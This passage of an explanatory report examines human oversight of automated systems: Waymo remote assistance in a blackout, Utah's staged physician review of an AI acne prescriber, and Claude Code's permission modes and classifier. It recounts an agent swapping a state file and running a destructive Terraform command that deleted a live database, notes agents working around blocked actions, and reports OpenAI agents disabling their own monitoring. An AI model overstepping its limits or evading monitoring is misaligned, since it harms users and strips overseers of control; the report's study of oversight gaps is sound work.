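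Accounts of the cause differ. CBS News reported that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base, while Waymo blames the backlog. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, considered both explanations and a third, that the cars had rejected everything the agents suggested. Waymo's cars are designed to pull over if they lose their connection. A backlog therefore explains better than a network failure why cars waited in the middle of junctions, though both may have occurred. A backlog is also harder for a car to detect, because the connection still works while the car waits for an answer.

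### Why 70 agents can be enough one day and too few the next

With 3,000 cars and 70 agents, there are about 43 cars for every agent. Whether that is enough agents depends on how often the cars send questions and how long each one takes to answer. Waymo publishes neither figure in detail, so the numbers below are assumptions, except for the 70 agents and 3,000 cars.

If an agent needs 30 seconds per request, 70 agents can handle 140 requests a minute. If each car sends one request an hour, the agents receive 50 a minute on average and are busy only about a third of the time. If the cars run into trouble independently of one another, the number of requests per minute has a standard deviation of about 7 (the square root of 50), so it would almost never exceed 140.

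In a blackout, the cars all run into trouble for the same reason. Suppose 1,000 cars are affected, and each asks again 4 minutes after it gets an answer. If W is the mean time from a request to its answer, each car sends one request every 4 + W minutes, so together they send 1000 / (4 + W) requests a minute. The agents can answer only 140, so the queue grows until the two are equal:

1000 / (4 + W) = 140, so W = 1000 / 140 − 4 ≈ 3.1 minutes

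At any moment, about 440 of the 1,000 cars are waiting for an answer (140 × 3.1). The delay settles at 3.1 minutes only because a waiting car can't send another request. The table shows the delay under other assumptions, with agents always spending 30 seconds on each answer.

| Situation | Requests answered per minute | Mean time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cars, 70 agents, next question after 4 minutes | 140 | 3.1 minutes |
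| The same with 829 cars | 140 | 1.9 minutes |
| 1,000 cars, two agents needed for every answer | 70 | 10.3 minutes |
| 1,000 cars, 120 agents | 222 | about 0.5 minutes |
| 1,000 cars, 70 agents, next question after 8 minutes | 118 | about 0.5 minutes |

With up to about 630 cars, the agents keep up, and no car waits much longer than the 30 seconds an answer takes. Beyond that, every additional car lengthens the wait for all the others. Waymo writes that its confirmation checks had worked well in smaller outages, which this threshold would explain. A company's staffing can pass every test for years and then be insufficient one afternoon because its fleet has grown or the outage is larger.

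A ratio based on averages doesn't show this because it doesn't depend on when the requests arrive. A thousand requests spread over an hour would take up 12% of the agents' time. If the same thousand arrived together, the last would wait more than 7 minutes.

The example leaves out the rest of the fleet. If the other 2,000 cars each kept sending one request an hour, the mean time to an answer would rise to more than 5 minutes. The example also ignores that not every agent is certified for every request. On the other hand, Waymo's 829 cars were probably not all in the affected area at once, and they requested confirmation at only some of the dark signals. The calculation therefore shows how a backlog forms, but not how long the cars in San Francisco actually waited.

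The table also shows that the remedies for the two incidents conflict. A second reader for every answer might have caught the mistake in Austin, but would more than triple the delay in a blackout. Waymo would have to reserve second readers for the few questions where a wrong answer could kill someone.

The order in which agents answer also matters. Smith noticed in pictures from San Francisco that some robotaxis were blocking others, and suggests that clearing the jam may require freeing particular cars first. If the queue treats each car separately, agents could answer the next hundred requests for cars that cannot move until someone frees the one in front.

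### Fewer questions after the blackout

Waymo mostly chose to reduce the number of questions. It began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", and said it was refining the confirmation checks, which dated from its early deployment. It also promised better emergency plans and more training for first responders. In the table, halving how often the cars ask questions has about the same effect as hiring 50 more agents.

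This is probably the right priority, but each confirmation was also a check on the software, and outsiders can't measure the effect of dropping it. Little is lost if agents almost always confirmed what the car was about to do, but if they often stopped a car from entering a junction at the wrong moment, cars that proceed by themselves will make some of those mistakes. Waymo knows how often its agents disagreed with the software, but it told Markey that the share of requests that change a car's plan is confidential.

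During the blackout, Waymo also paused its service and directed the fleet to pull over and park. An instruction to the whole fleet doesn't need one agent per car, so it avoids the queue for agents, provided the cars can find somewhere to stop. The instruction would have helped more before the junctions filled up.

Waymo cars were involved in gridlock again during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked for statewide standards for robotaxis during major events and emergencies. A fix for power cuts would not necessarily help during such events, because crowds and closed streets may lead many cars to send remote agents questions at once, and those questions may differ from the ones a power cut raises.

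### Rules for remote staff

Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University and a former adviser to NHTSA, wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and to make sure that companies have backup staff for a catastrophic failure. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), she argues that remote staff are there for when the system does not respond as it should. Koopman says in the same article that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* reports that he called the blackout an "operational management failure". The queueing example supports both experts' arguments, since an earthquake would produce a similar surge of questions and might also cut some of the agents' connections.

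Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, takes nearly the opposite view and told CBS News that less human interference would make the cars safer. He may be right about dark signals, if the software handles them well. But the Austin car drove on because of a person after its software had stopped it, so even that case is at least as much a reason to use human answers better as to use fewer of them.

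California has gone furthest with binding rules. On 28 April 2026, its Department of Motor Vehicles adopted regulations that set licensing and training requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and report cases in which a car becomes immobilised. Local emergency officials can close an area to robotaxis electronically, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. Some of the rules took effect at once, and others were to take effect over the following months.

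These rules address several of the failures in San Francisco, especially the hour on hold. The department's summary includes no maximum number of cars per agent and no time limit for answering a car, two issues central to the backlog. It is also unclear how a car waiting for an answer in a blocked junction would obey an order to leave within minutes. In a separate process, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the passenger service, asked Waymo for more information on its procedures for rider safety during disruptions. Waymo supplied it in May, according to Huneycutt (2026), a commission official.

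Markey's report found no federal standards for remote assistance as of March 2026. However, NHTSA does attach training and reporting requirements to an exemption it granted to one company, Amazon's Zoox, whose remote staff also give only guidance. German law, by contrast, requires a technical supervisor for driverless cars. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he was preparing a bill on where remote staff may work, how long signals may take, what qualifications staff need and what companies must report.

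Waymo responds to such proposals by arguing that remote assistance is a limited, supporting function and that the safety of the whole service matters more. It reports that its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas over its first 127 million driverless miles. It also argues that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well the cars drive. Cummings told *Wired* that the companies withhold the numbers because they would show "how not-capable these systems really are".

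Waymo's crash record, if it holds up, is a good reason not to ban the service over these two incidents. It is a weaker reason to keep the request figures secret, because a low average crash rate doesn't show what happens when a thousand cars need help at once. Of Markey's proposals, mandatory reporting would be more useful than a limit on signal delay, which would have made little difference in either city because the Austin agent was in the United States and the San Francisco delays lasted minutes. If a regulator had the real number of requests per hour, the time each one takes and the share of wrong answers, it could replace the assumed figures above and work out how large an emergency the 70 agents could handle.

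## An AI prescriber in Utah and its physician reviewers

On 5 October 2026, an app from the New York company Nolla Health began writing prescriptions for acne cream for adults in Utah. These prescriptions can wait until a physician has time to read them, whereas Waymo's remote agents have seconds to answer a waiting car. Physicians check the app's work, but under the company's agreement with the state, they have less power over each prescription as the app builds up a record. Bruce (2026) reported the state's approval in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

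Utah normally lets only licensed people prescribe. Under the one-year agreement, the state's licensing division will not enforce that rule against Nolla for this one service. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Authorized AI Pilots* summarises the terms and stresses that the state does not endorse the product. Every prescription, including those no physician has read, carries a licensed physician's name, and patients can still sue for malpractice.

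### What the app may prescribe

A patient proves their identity, fills in a medical questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. The app scores the acne, chooses a treatment and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), it can choose from only eight medicines, all applied to the skin. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid as examples. The app may not prescribe pills, hormones or isotretinoin, a powerful oral acne drug better known as Accutane.

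Some answers trigger a "hard stop", which blocks the prescription or passes the patient to a physician. The triggers include:

- an age under 18
- severe acne (a score above 3.5 on a standard scale)
- pregnancy, plans to become pregnant, or breastfeeding
- a weakened immune system or organ impairment
- a past reaction to one of the medicines

The app also refers patients when it has low confidence in its recommendation, according to KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*. As with the robots that ask for help, this does not protect a patient whom the app misjudges with high confidence. Patients can message a physician at any time, and pharmacists learn that a prescription came from AI and have a physician they can contact. A pharmacist may spot a dangerous combination of drugs but probably has no photograph to check the diagnosis against.

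### From approving to sampling

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | First 100 | Next 400 | Everyone after that |
| Minimum length | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | |
| Review | Two physicians approve each prescription before it goes out | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | A physician reviews at least 10% of cases each month, plus any with an escalation or side effect |
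| If no physician acts | The patient gets no drug | The patient gets the drug | The patient gets the drug |

The minimum stage lengths come from Nolla's announcement, as reported in The Pulse of NH's *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). Under these minimums, stage 3 cannot begin before 28 December 2026. News reports disagree about the last stage. KDXU describes a weekly sample, but the state's page describes a monthly one.

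In stage 1 the physicians are in the loop. If they are busy or unsure, the patient waits, which is acceptable for acne. In stage 2 a physician who finds a mistake can no longer prevent it. If the physician reads the cases once a week, a wrong prescription will have been out for three or four days on average before the physician sees it. The review is still useful when the mistake is a cream that irritates the skin, because most of the treatment lies ahead and the physician can tell the patient to stop, but it comes too late to prevent a severe allergic reaction to the first dose.

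By stage 3, a physician may never see nine out of ten prescriptions. Review could improve later prescriptions but has no effect on these, just as the forest pilot's labels could improve later flights but not the one in progress.

To advance to the next stage, Nolla needs written approval from the state, at least 95% agreement between the app and the reviewing physicians, and no missed hard stops. The company has also set a target of zero serious adverse events. If a severe adverse event or critical system failure occurs at any stage, the app returns to full physician review, and Nolla must report the incident within 24 hours.

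### What 100 clean cases can show

If the physicians find no errors in the 100 prescriptions of stage 1, the app's true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. With a true error rate of p, the chance of 100 correct prescriptions in a row is (1 − p)^100, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%. For n cases with no errors, the upper limit is roughly 3/n.

That assumes the reviewers notice every error. If they catch only 70%, an assumed figure, the limit has to be divided by 0.7.

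| Cases reviewed without finding an error | Limit if reviewers catch everything | Limit if they catch 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (end of stage 1) | 3% | 4.3% |
| 500 (end of stage 2) | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.34% |

The last row is included because two other companies in the Utah programme, August AI and Legion Health, must have 1,250 cases reviewed before they move to sampling. Their systems only refill prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Nolla's app also makes the diagnosis, but it moves to sampling after 500 cases. The state can defend the smaller number by citing the lower risk of acne creams and the second physician in stage 1. If each of the two physicians independently caught 70% of errors, together they would catch 91%, and the limit after 100 cases would be 3.3%. But they are unlikely to be fully independent if they look at the same photographs, and a second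 Waymo agent would have had the same problem.

Nolla needs a 95% agreement rate to advance, which allows five disagreements in 100 cases. With so few cases, luck matters a good deal. An app that physicians would overrule 8% of the time in the long run has an 18% chance of meeting the target in its first 100 cases. If they would overrule it 10% of the time, the chance is about 6%.

The strictness of the rule on hard stops depends on how many patients have a reason to be stopped. If five of the first 100 do, and the app stops all five, it could still be missing up to 45% of such patients in the long run. Reviewers also can't detect some misses. If a patient does not mention a pregnancy on the questionnaire, a physician who reads the same questionnaire won't discover it.

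A similar problem arises when one total covers several drugs, as it did in Utah's first prescribing pilot. In the pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic processes renewals, originally for 192 drugs according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in an April letter that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state refused to suspend the pilot, but it removed two drugs and changed the rule for leaving the first stage, which now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of medications instead of 250 in total.

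The change greatly reduces the error rate that could go undetected. If 250 prescriptions were spread evenly over ten groups, each group would have 25, and finding no errors would still be consistent with an error rate of up to about 11% in any one group. With 250 per group, the limit is 1.2%. Nolla's first 100 patients, spread evenly over eight medicines, would give 12 or 13 patients each and a limit of about 21% per medicine. Most patients will probably receive a few common treatments, leaving even less evidence about the others.

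### Physicians who accept wrong advice

The 70% catch rate may be too high, because people who check a computer's advice tend to accept it even when it is wrong. Several experiments have measured this tendency, known as automation bias, in clinicians.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The gap reflects both the harm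 from the bad advice and the benefit the second group got from good advice on the same three cases. The trial still shows that a training course is not enough to protect physicians from bad advice.

A larger randomised study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), gave 457 US hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, their diagnoses were right 73% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had based its advice on, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant.

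*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to measuring how often reviewers catch an AI's mistakes. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned mammograms to standard risk categories while seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Each experience group chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists chose correctly in 20% of cases and the most experienced in 46%.

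None of these clinicians was reviewing acne prescriptions. A physician may find it easier to see that a patient's acne is too severe for a cream than to choose an exact mammogram category, where a close answer still counts as an error. But the experiments contained far more errors than Nolla's reviewers should expect, and rare errors are easier to miss, as the Tempe investigators noted. It would be unwise to assume a catch rate above 70% without measuring it.

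A low catch rate also makes the app look better. If the app is wrong 7% of the time and physicians catch 70% of the errors, they disagree with it in 4.9% of cases, and it passes the 95% test. If they catch only 46%, an app that is wrong almost 11% of the time would pass. Both figures assume that physicians never reject a correct prescription. Saunders and colleagues' Atari overseer had the same problem, because when it missed a dangerous action, that action went into the training data as safe. In Utah, each error that physicians miss counts as agreement with the app, and therefore as evidence for reducing their oversight.

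Nolla already reports high agreement. Digital Trends' *A US state just approved an AI doctor* gives the company's figure as over 97%, with only minor adjustments in the remaining cases, while NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* gives over 96% in internal tests. These figures would mean much more if the physicians had chosen a treatment before they saw the app's choice. According to public descriptions of stage 1, two physicians independently review and approve each prescription, which suggests that they work separately from each other but see the app's choice before making their own judgment.

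Two remedies would take fairly little effort. One of the two physicians could prescribe from the photographs and questionnaire alone, and someone could then compare that decision with the app's. Nolla could also add made-up cases with known errors to the review queue and count how many the physicians catch. If a reviewer caught 35 of 50 such cases, the measured catch rate would be 70%, which could replace an assumed rate.

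### What a monthly sample misses

In stage 3, the number of cases a physician reads depends on how many prescriptions the app issues. Suppose it issues 200 a month, so that the 10% minimum is 20 cases, and 1% of prescriptions are wrong. The chance that the sample contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%. If reviewers catch 70% of the errors they see, the chance that they find at least one is 13%. In most months they would report no errors, although the app was making about two a month.

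| Prescriptions a month | Cases sampled | Chance that the sample contains an error | Average number of errors outside the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 18% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 63% | 9 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 99% | 45 |

As the service grows, the state can estimate its error rate better, but more patients are left with mistakes that no physician has seen. A regulator can use sampling to decide whether to let the service continue, though sampling does very little to protect individual patients.

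Small samples are also slow to reveal a change. If a software update raised the error rate from 1% to 5%, a sample of 20 would contain no errors about 36% of the time. A sample with one error would be hard to interpret, because samples with one error are fairly common at the old rate too.

In addition to the random sample, the plan has physicians review every case with a reported side effect. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients also have weekly check-ins and move to a clinician if the treatment isn't working. These checks should catch mistakes that patients notice. The random sample is most needed for mistakes that patients miss, such as a misdiagnosis of a skin condition that looks like acne and improves for a while.

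### Low-risk drugs and rare harms

The best argument for the pilot is the choice of drugs. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, told reporters that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The app can choose from only eight medicines, so it cannot make the kind of mistake that a system with a full pharmacy could. The state is generally less willing to test AI where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, and acne creams are an easy case under that rule. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, calls acne "comparatively low risk" in KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

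For many patients the alternative is no treatment. Nolla says that about 100,000 people in Utah have active acne, only about 10% of them ever see a dermatologist, the average wait is 61 days, and 11 counties have no dermatologist. If the company's figures are roughly right, an app with a 1% error rate could do more good than harm. A fair test would compare the app's patients with similar people who have to wait for an appointment.

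The state also seems to have learned from the dispute over Doctronic. Nolla met the licensing board before the approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews, which reduces the risk that reviewers go easy on a company they work with. FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that Utah dermatologists will also help with oversight, and the state plans to have independent auditors examine the app's decision logs. Releasing the app in stages is also more cautious than releasing it fully at once. Nearly a year after Doctronic's pilot began, the state's record still listed it in the first stage, so the state does not advance companies automatically.

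John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told reporters that AI tools should not practise medicine on their own and that he doubts they can meet the standards required of humans. He is probably too pessimistic about AI prescribing for mild acne. The stronger objections concern the limits of evidence from only 500 patients.

The first is rare harm. If the app overlooked a serious problem in one patient in 2,000, there would be a 78% chance that none of the first 500 patients was affected. In that case, the app would reach stage 3 with a perfect record, and a 10% sample would then usually miss the first case. Reports of side effects might reveal the mistake, but only after the patient had been harmed.

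The patients may also change. Those who sign up in the first weeks could be younger, healthier or more comfortable with apps than those who come later, so the error rate measured on the first group may not hold for the second. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that he hopes to offer the service from the age of 13. The company is also exploring birth control, where a wrong prescription can do far more harm than the wrong cream. Results from adults with acne would not be enough to justify either extension.

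Software changes raise the same difficulty, because an update can introduce errors that were absent from the versions of the app that handled the first 500 cases. The agreement's terms, as summarised by the state and in Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), tie a return to full review to adverse events and failures, but don't mention one after an update. Sending the next 100 prescriptions to physicians after each major update would make some patients wait an extra day or two, a minor drawback when the condition is acne.

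## Coding agents that ask permission before they act

The physicians in Utah judge one kind of decision and can take their time, while a programmer who supervises a coding agent may have to approve dozens or hundreds of different actions a day, often in the middle of other work. A coding agent is a program built on a language model that carries out plain-language instructions by reading and editing files and running commands. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is a widely used example.

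### What happens when the user is silent

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that users could not give it a large task and leave it unattended under this default. Users can write "allow" rules, which let matching actions run without a prompt, and "deny" rules, which block matching actions in every mode. In auto mode, a second language model, called the classifier, reviews risky actions in the user's place. Anthropic began making auto mode the default on 14 August 2026.

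The table follows Anthropic's documentation from November 2026.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | If the user does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Mostly reading | The agent waits |
| Manual with an "allow" rule | Also any action that matches the rule | Matching actions run; others wait |
| Accept edits | Also file changes in the working folder | Those changes go ahead; most other actions wait |
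| Plan | Reading and exploring | The agent edits nothing until the user approves its plan |
| Auto | Reading, edits in the working folder and whatever the classifier permits | Permitted actions run; the agent looks for another way around blocked ones |
| Don't ask | Reading and pre-approved actions | Claude Code refuses everything else |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | The action runs |

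In manual mode the user is in the loop, and a late reply only delays the work. In auto mode the user is on the loop for most actions, and the classifier can block an action before it runs. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to prompting the user and waiting for a reply. In an unattended run, where nobody can reply, the agent skips the blocked action and continues with the rest of its work.

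When the agent attempts one of the most destructive deletions in auto mode, such as deleting the user's entire home folder, a prompt appears in the terminal with a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, Claude Code refuses the deletion, whereas at level 6 of the automation scale silence counts as consent.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people used these controls before auto mode became the default. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the agent's start and its next stop.)

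Anthropic concludes that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but watch the agent and intervene when necessary. This is plausible, but the figures combine all interactive sessions, so they do not show that the people who approve everything automatically are the ones who interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up early, and they may attempt harder tasks.

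An interruption does not necessarily prevent harm. Claude classified the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions, because Anthropic's privacy rules kept its researchers from reading the sessions. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17% of cases, users interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study did not measure how many dangerous actions users stopped or missed.

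### What a 93% approval rate can mean

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Users may accept so many because they no longer read the prompts, a habit known as approval fatigue, or because they read them and find nearly all the requests harmless.

Suppose 5 of 1,000 permission prompts are for harmful actions, and the user approves 93% of all prompts at random. On average, the user then approves 5 × 0.93 = 4.65 harmful actions and rejects about 70 harmless ones. A careful user could have the same approval rate by rejecting all 5 harmful actions and 65 others that were unnecessary or badly chosen. The approval rate alone therefore does not show how many harmful actions a user approves.

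To measure how often people reject dangerous permission requests, someone has to plant one and see who rejects it. Anthropic paid for such a test with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would have no effect if approved. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

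This is strong evidence for the first reading, but it probably exaggerates the problem. The testers worked in an artificial environment, with none of their own files at risk. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the test concerned permission prompts. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that auto mode was safe.

The results also suggest that an inattentive human would add little to the classifier. The classifier stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers had rejected only 6 of the 116 it let through.

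*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests. Just under half said they read them carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, and the true ones may well be worse.

The second reading is partly right too, since most commands in ordinary programming are routine. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they clearly engage with some requests. But they often reject a plan because they prefer another approach, which takes less technical knowledge than spotting a dangerous command.

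Even people who read each prompt may approve actions they should reject. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who received a prompt for every action allowed 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the excessive ones. For example, 30 of 34 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Like the physicians who accepted wrong advice, people find it hard to reject something that looks helpful.

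Another group in Yan's experiment first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, which only postponed those decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group prompted for every action. Yan added some participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

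### What the classifier misses

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter blocks anything that looks doubtful, and a slower check then reconsiders only what the filter flagged. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved.

Anthropic tested an early version on three sets of actions:

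| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by its own staff's agents | Blocked although harmless | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | Let through | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut needless blocks from 850 to 40 in 10,000, but more than doubled the misses. The designers of the Atari Blocker made the opposite choice and accepted many needless blocks. Anthropic's choice makes sense because people can switch the tool off, and constant obstruction would drive some of them to bypass permissions. A quarter of interactive sessions already started with permissions bypassed.

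The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for accidents, but also the least certain. With only 52 cases, the true rate could be roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from Anthropic's own staff, who had refused the actions or found them afterwards, so dangers that nobody noticed are missing. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action.

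With the 17% miss rate, the classifier would let through 0.85 of the five harmful actions in the example on average, compared with 4.65 for random approval. Simon Willison, a software developer, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points to the 11% of dangerous commands it missed in the later test. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

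Auto mode also appeared safer in real use, though the evidence is less conclusive. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. A model graded the harm, and the sample included only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

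### What a careful user would do differently

A user would have to catch 80% of the harmful actions, about six times the testers' rate, to let through only one of the five. The user would have to work out what each command would change and whether the task required it, because rejecting more prompts at random would not achieve this.

Permission prompts often leave out information the user needs to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits anything the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues more generally that the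 information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself.

Checking 1,000 prompts this way, at 20 seconds each, would take more than five and a half hours. A sandbox, an isolated workspace that limits which files and network addresses the agent can reach, makes many of these prompts unnecessary. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic found that letting actions run freely inside a sandbox reduced prompts by 84%. That would leave 160 prompts, and a person could spend about two minutes on each in the same total time.

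*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) supports this approach with a model in which reviewers tire. Past a certain point, sending them more actions to review lets more harm through. This result was calculated rather than tested on people, but the testers' decline from 17% to 5% is consistent with it. A careful user should therefore want fewer prompts, provided that dangerous actions still trigger one or cannot do damage inside the sandbox.

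Firm limits also belong in "deny" rules. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier applies an instruction such as "don't deploy until I've checked" by rereading the conversation each time it reviews an action. If Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops that message, the classifier no longer applies the limit.

### How an agent deleted a course database

On 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs online courses, was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. That evening the agent deleted a different site's database, which held two and a half years of students' work, as he recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

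Both sites used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud equipment and records what it manages in a state file. Claude Code had advised keeping the two sites separate, but Grigorev wanted to save $5 to $10 a month. He had left the state file on his old computer, so Terraform found no record of the existing equipment and began to create duplicates. Grigorev noticed the long list of equipment being created, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

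Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old state file to the new computer. The agent replaced the current file with the old one without his noticing, so Terraform's list now contained the live course site. The agent then said it would run "terraform destroy" because that would be cleaner than deleting items one by one. Grigorev found this logical and let it continue. The command deleted the database, the network, the servers and the automatic backups.

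Fortune (2026) traces the accident to the setup mistake on the new laptop. Grigorev blames his reliance on the agent and on backups he had never fully tested. Both explanations are right, because the missing file caused the confusion and that reliance turned it into a disaster.

An ordinary permission prompt would probably not have helped, because Grigorev had already read the announcement and agreed with it, and the command looked the same whether the state file listed duplicates or the live site. A prompt that listed the database among the things to be deleted would have been much more likely to help. Terraform can show such a list, but his timeline describes the command as automatically approved. Today's auto mode would probably have stopped the agent, because its classifier blocks "terraform destroy" by default and Grigorev had not asked for that command.

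A sandbox on the laptop would have helped only if it had kept the agent away from the live AWS account. An agent confined to its own folder can still delete a remote database if it has network access and a valid password. Grigorev was considering separate accounts for development and live systems, which would have contained the damage.

Claude Code told its user beforehand which command it would run and, when he asked, told him that the database was gone. This kind of oversight assumes that an agent leaves its monitoring intact and reports truthfully. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed cases where this assumption failed, according to the ABC News report *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

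### Undo in place of a fast reaction

Grigorev discovered the mistake only after the command had finished. AWS staff then found a backup that he could not see and restored the database 24 hours after its deletion. By then, he had already begun to plan for permanently losing the data, which included a table of more than 1.9 million rows.

A working undo function gives the user more time to catch a mistake. Without one, the user must intervene before the command takes effect, which may leave only seconds. If a separate backup is kept for a week, the user has a week to notice the mistake. Software can therefore tolerate a slower supervisor than a car can, because an injury to a pedestrian cannot be undone.

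Anthropic lets Claude Code edit project files without consulting the classifier because programmers usually keep earlier versions in version control. Those versions don't include uncommitted changes, so before running a command that would discard such changes, Claude Code checks for them and passes the result to the classifier.

Some actions cannot be undone, such as publishing a password or sending an email that a customer then reads. In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 agent actions from its business customers and other developers, 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Claude made this estimate with limited context for each action and could not always tell real actions from tests.

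If the share of irreversible actions is anywhere near that low, people could review those actions properly and leave most of the others to automatic checks and backups. Salerno and colleagues recommend telling users in each prompt whether and how they can reverse the action, and requiring extra confirmation if they can't. Users are more likely to read these extra confirmations if they come up only eight times in a thousand prompts.

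The undo function must also survive the agent's mistake. Grigorev's automatic backups disappeared with the database because the same command could delete both. He now keeps copies outside Terraform's control, restores one every night to check that it works, and runs every destructive command himself. He also switched on deletion protection, which makes AWS refuse to delete the database, although an agent with sufficient access could switch it off.

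## What European and German law require of a human supervisor

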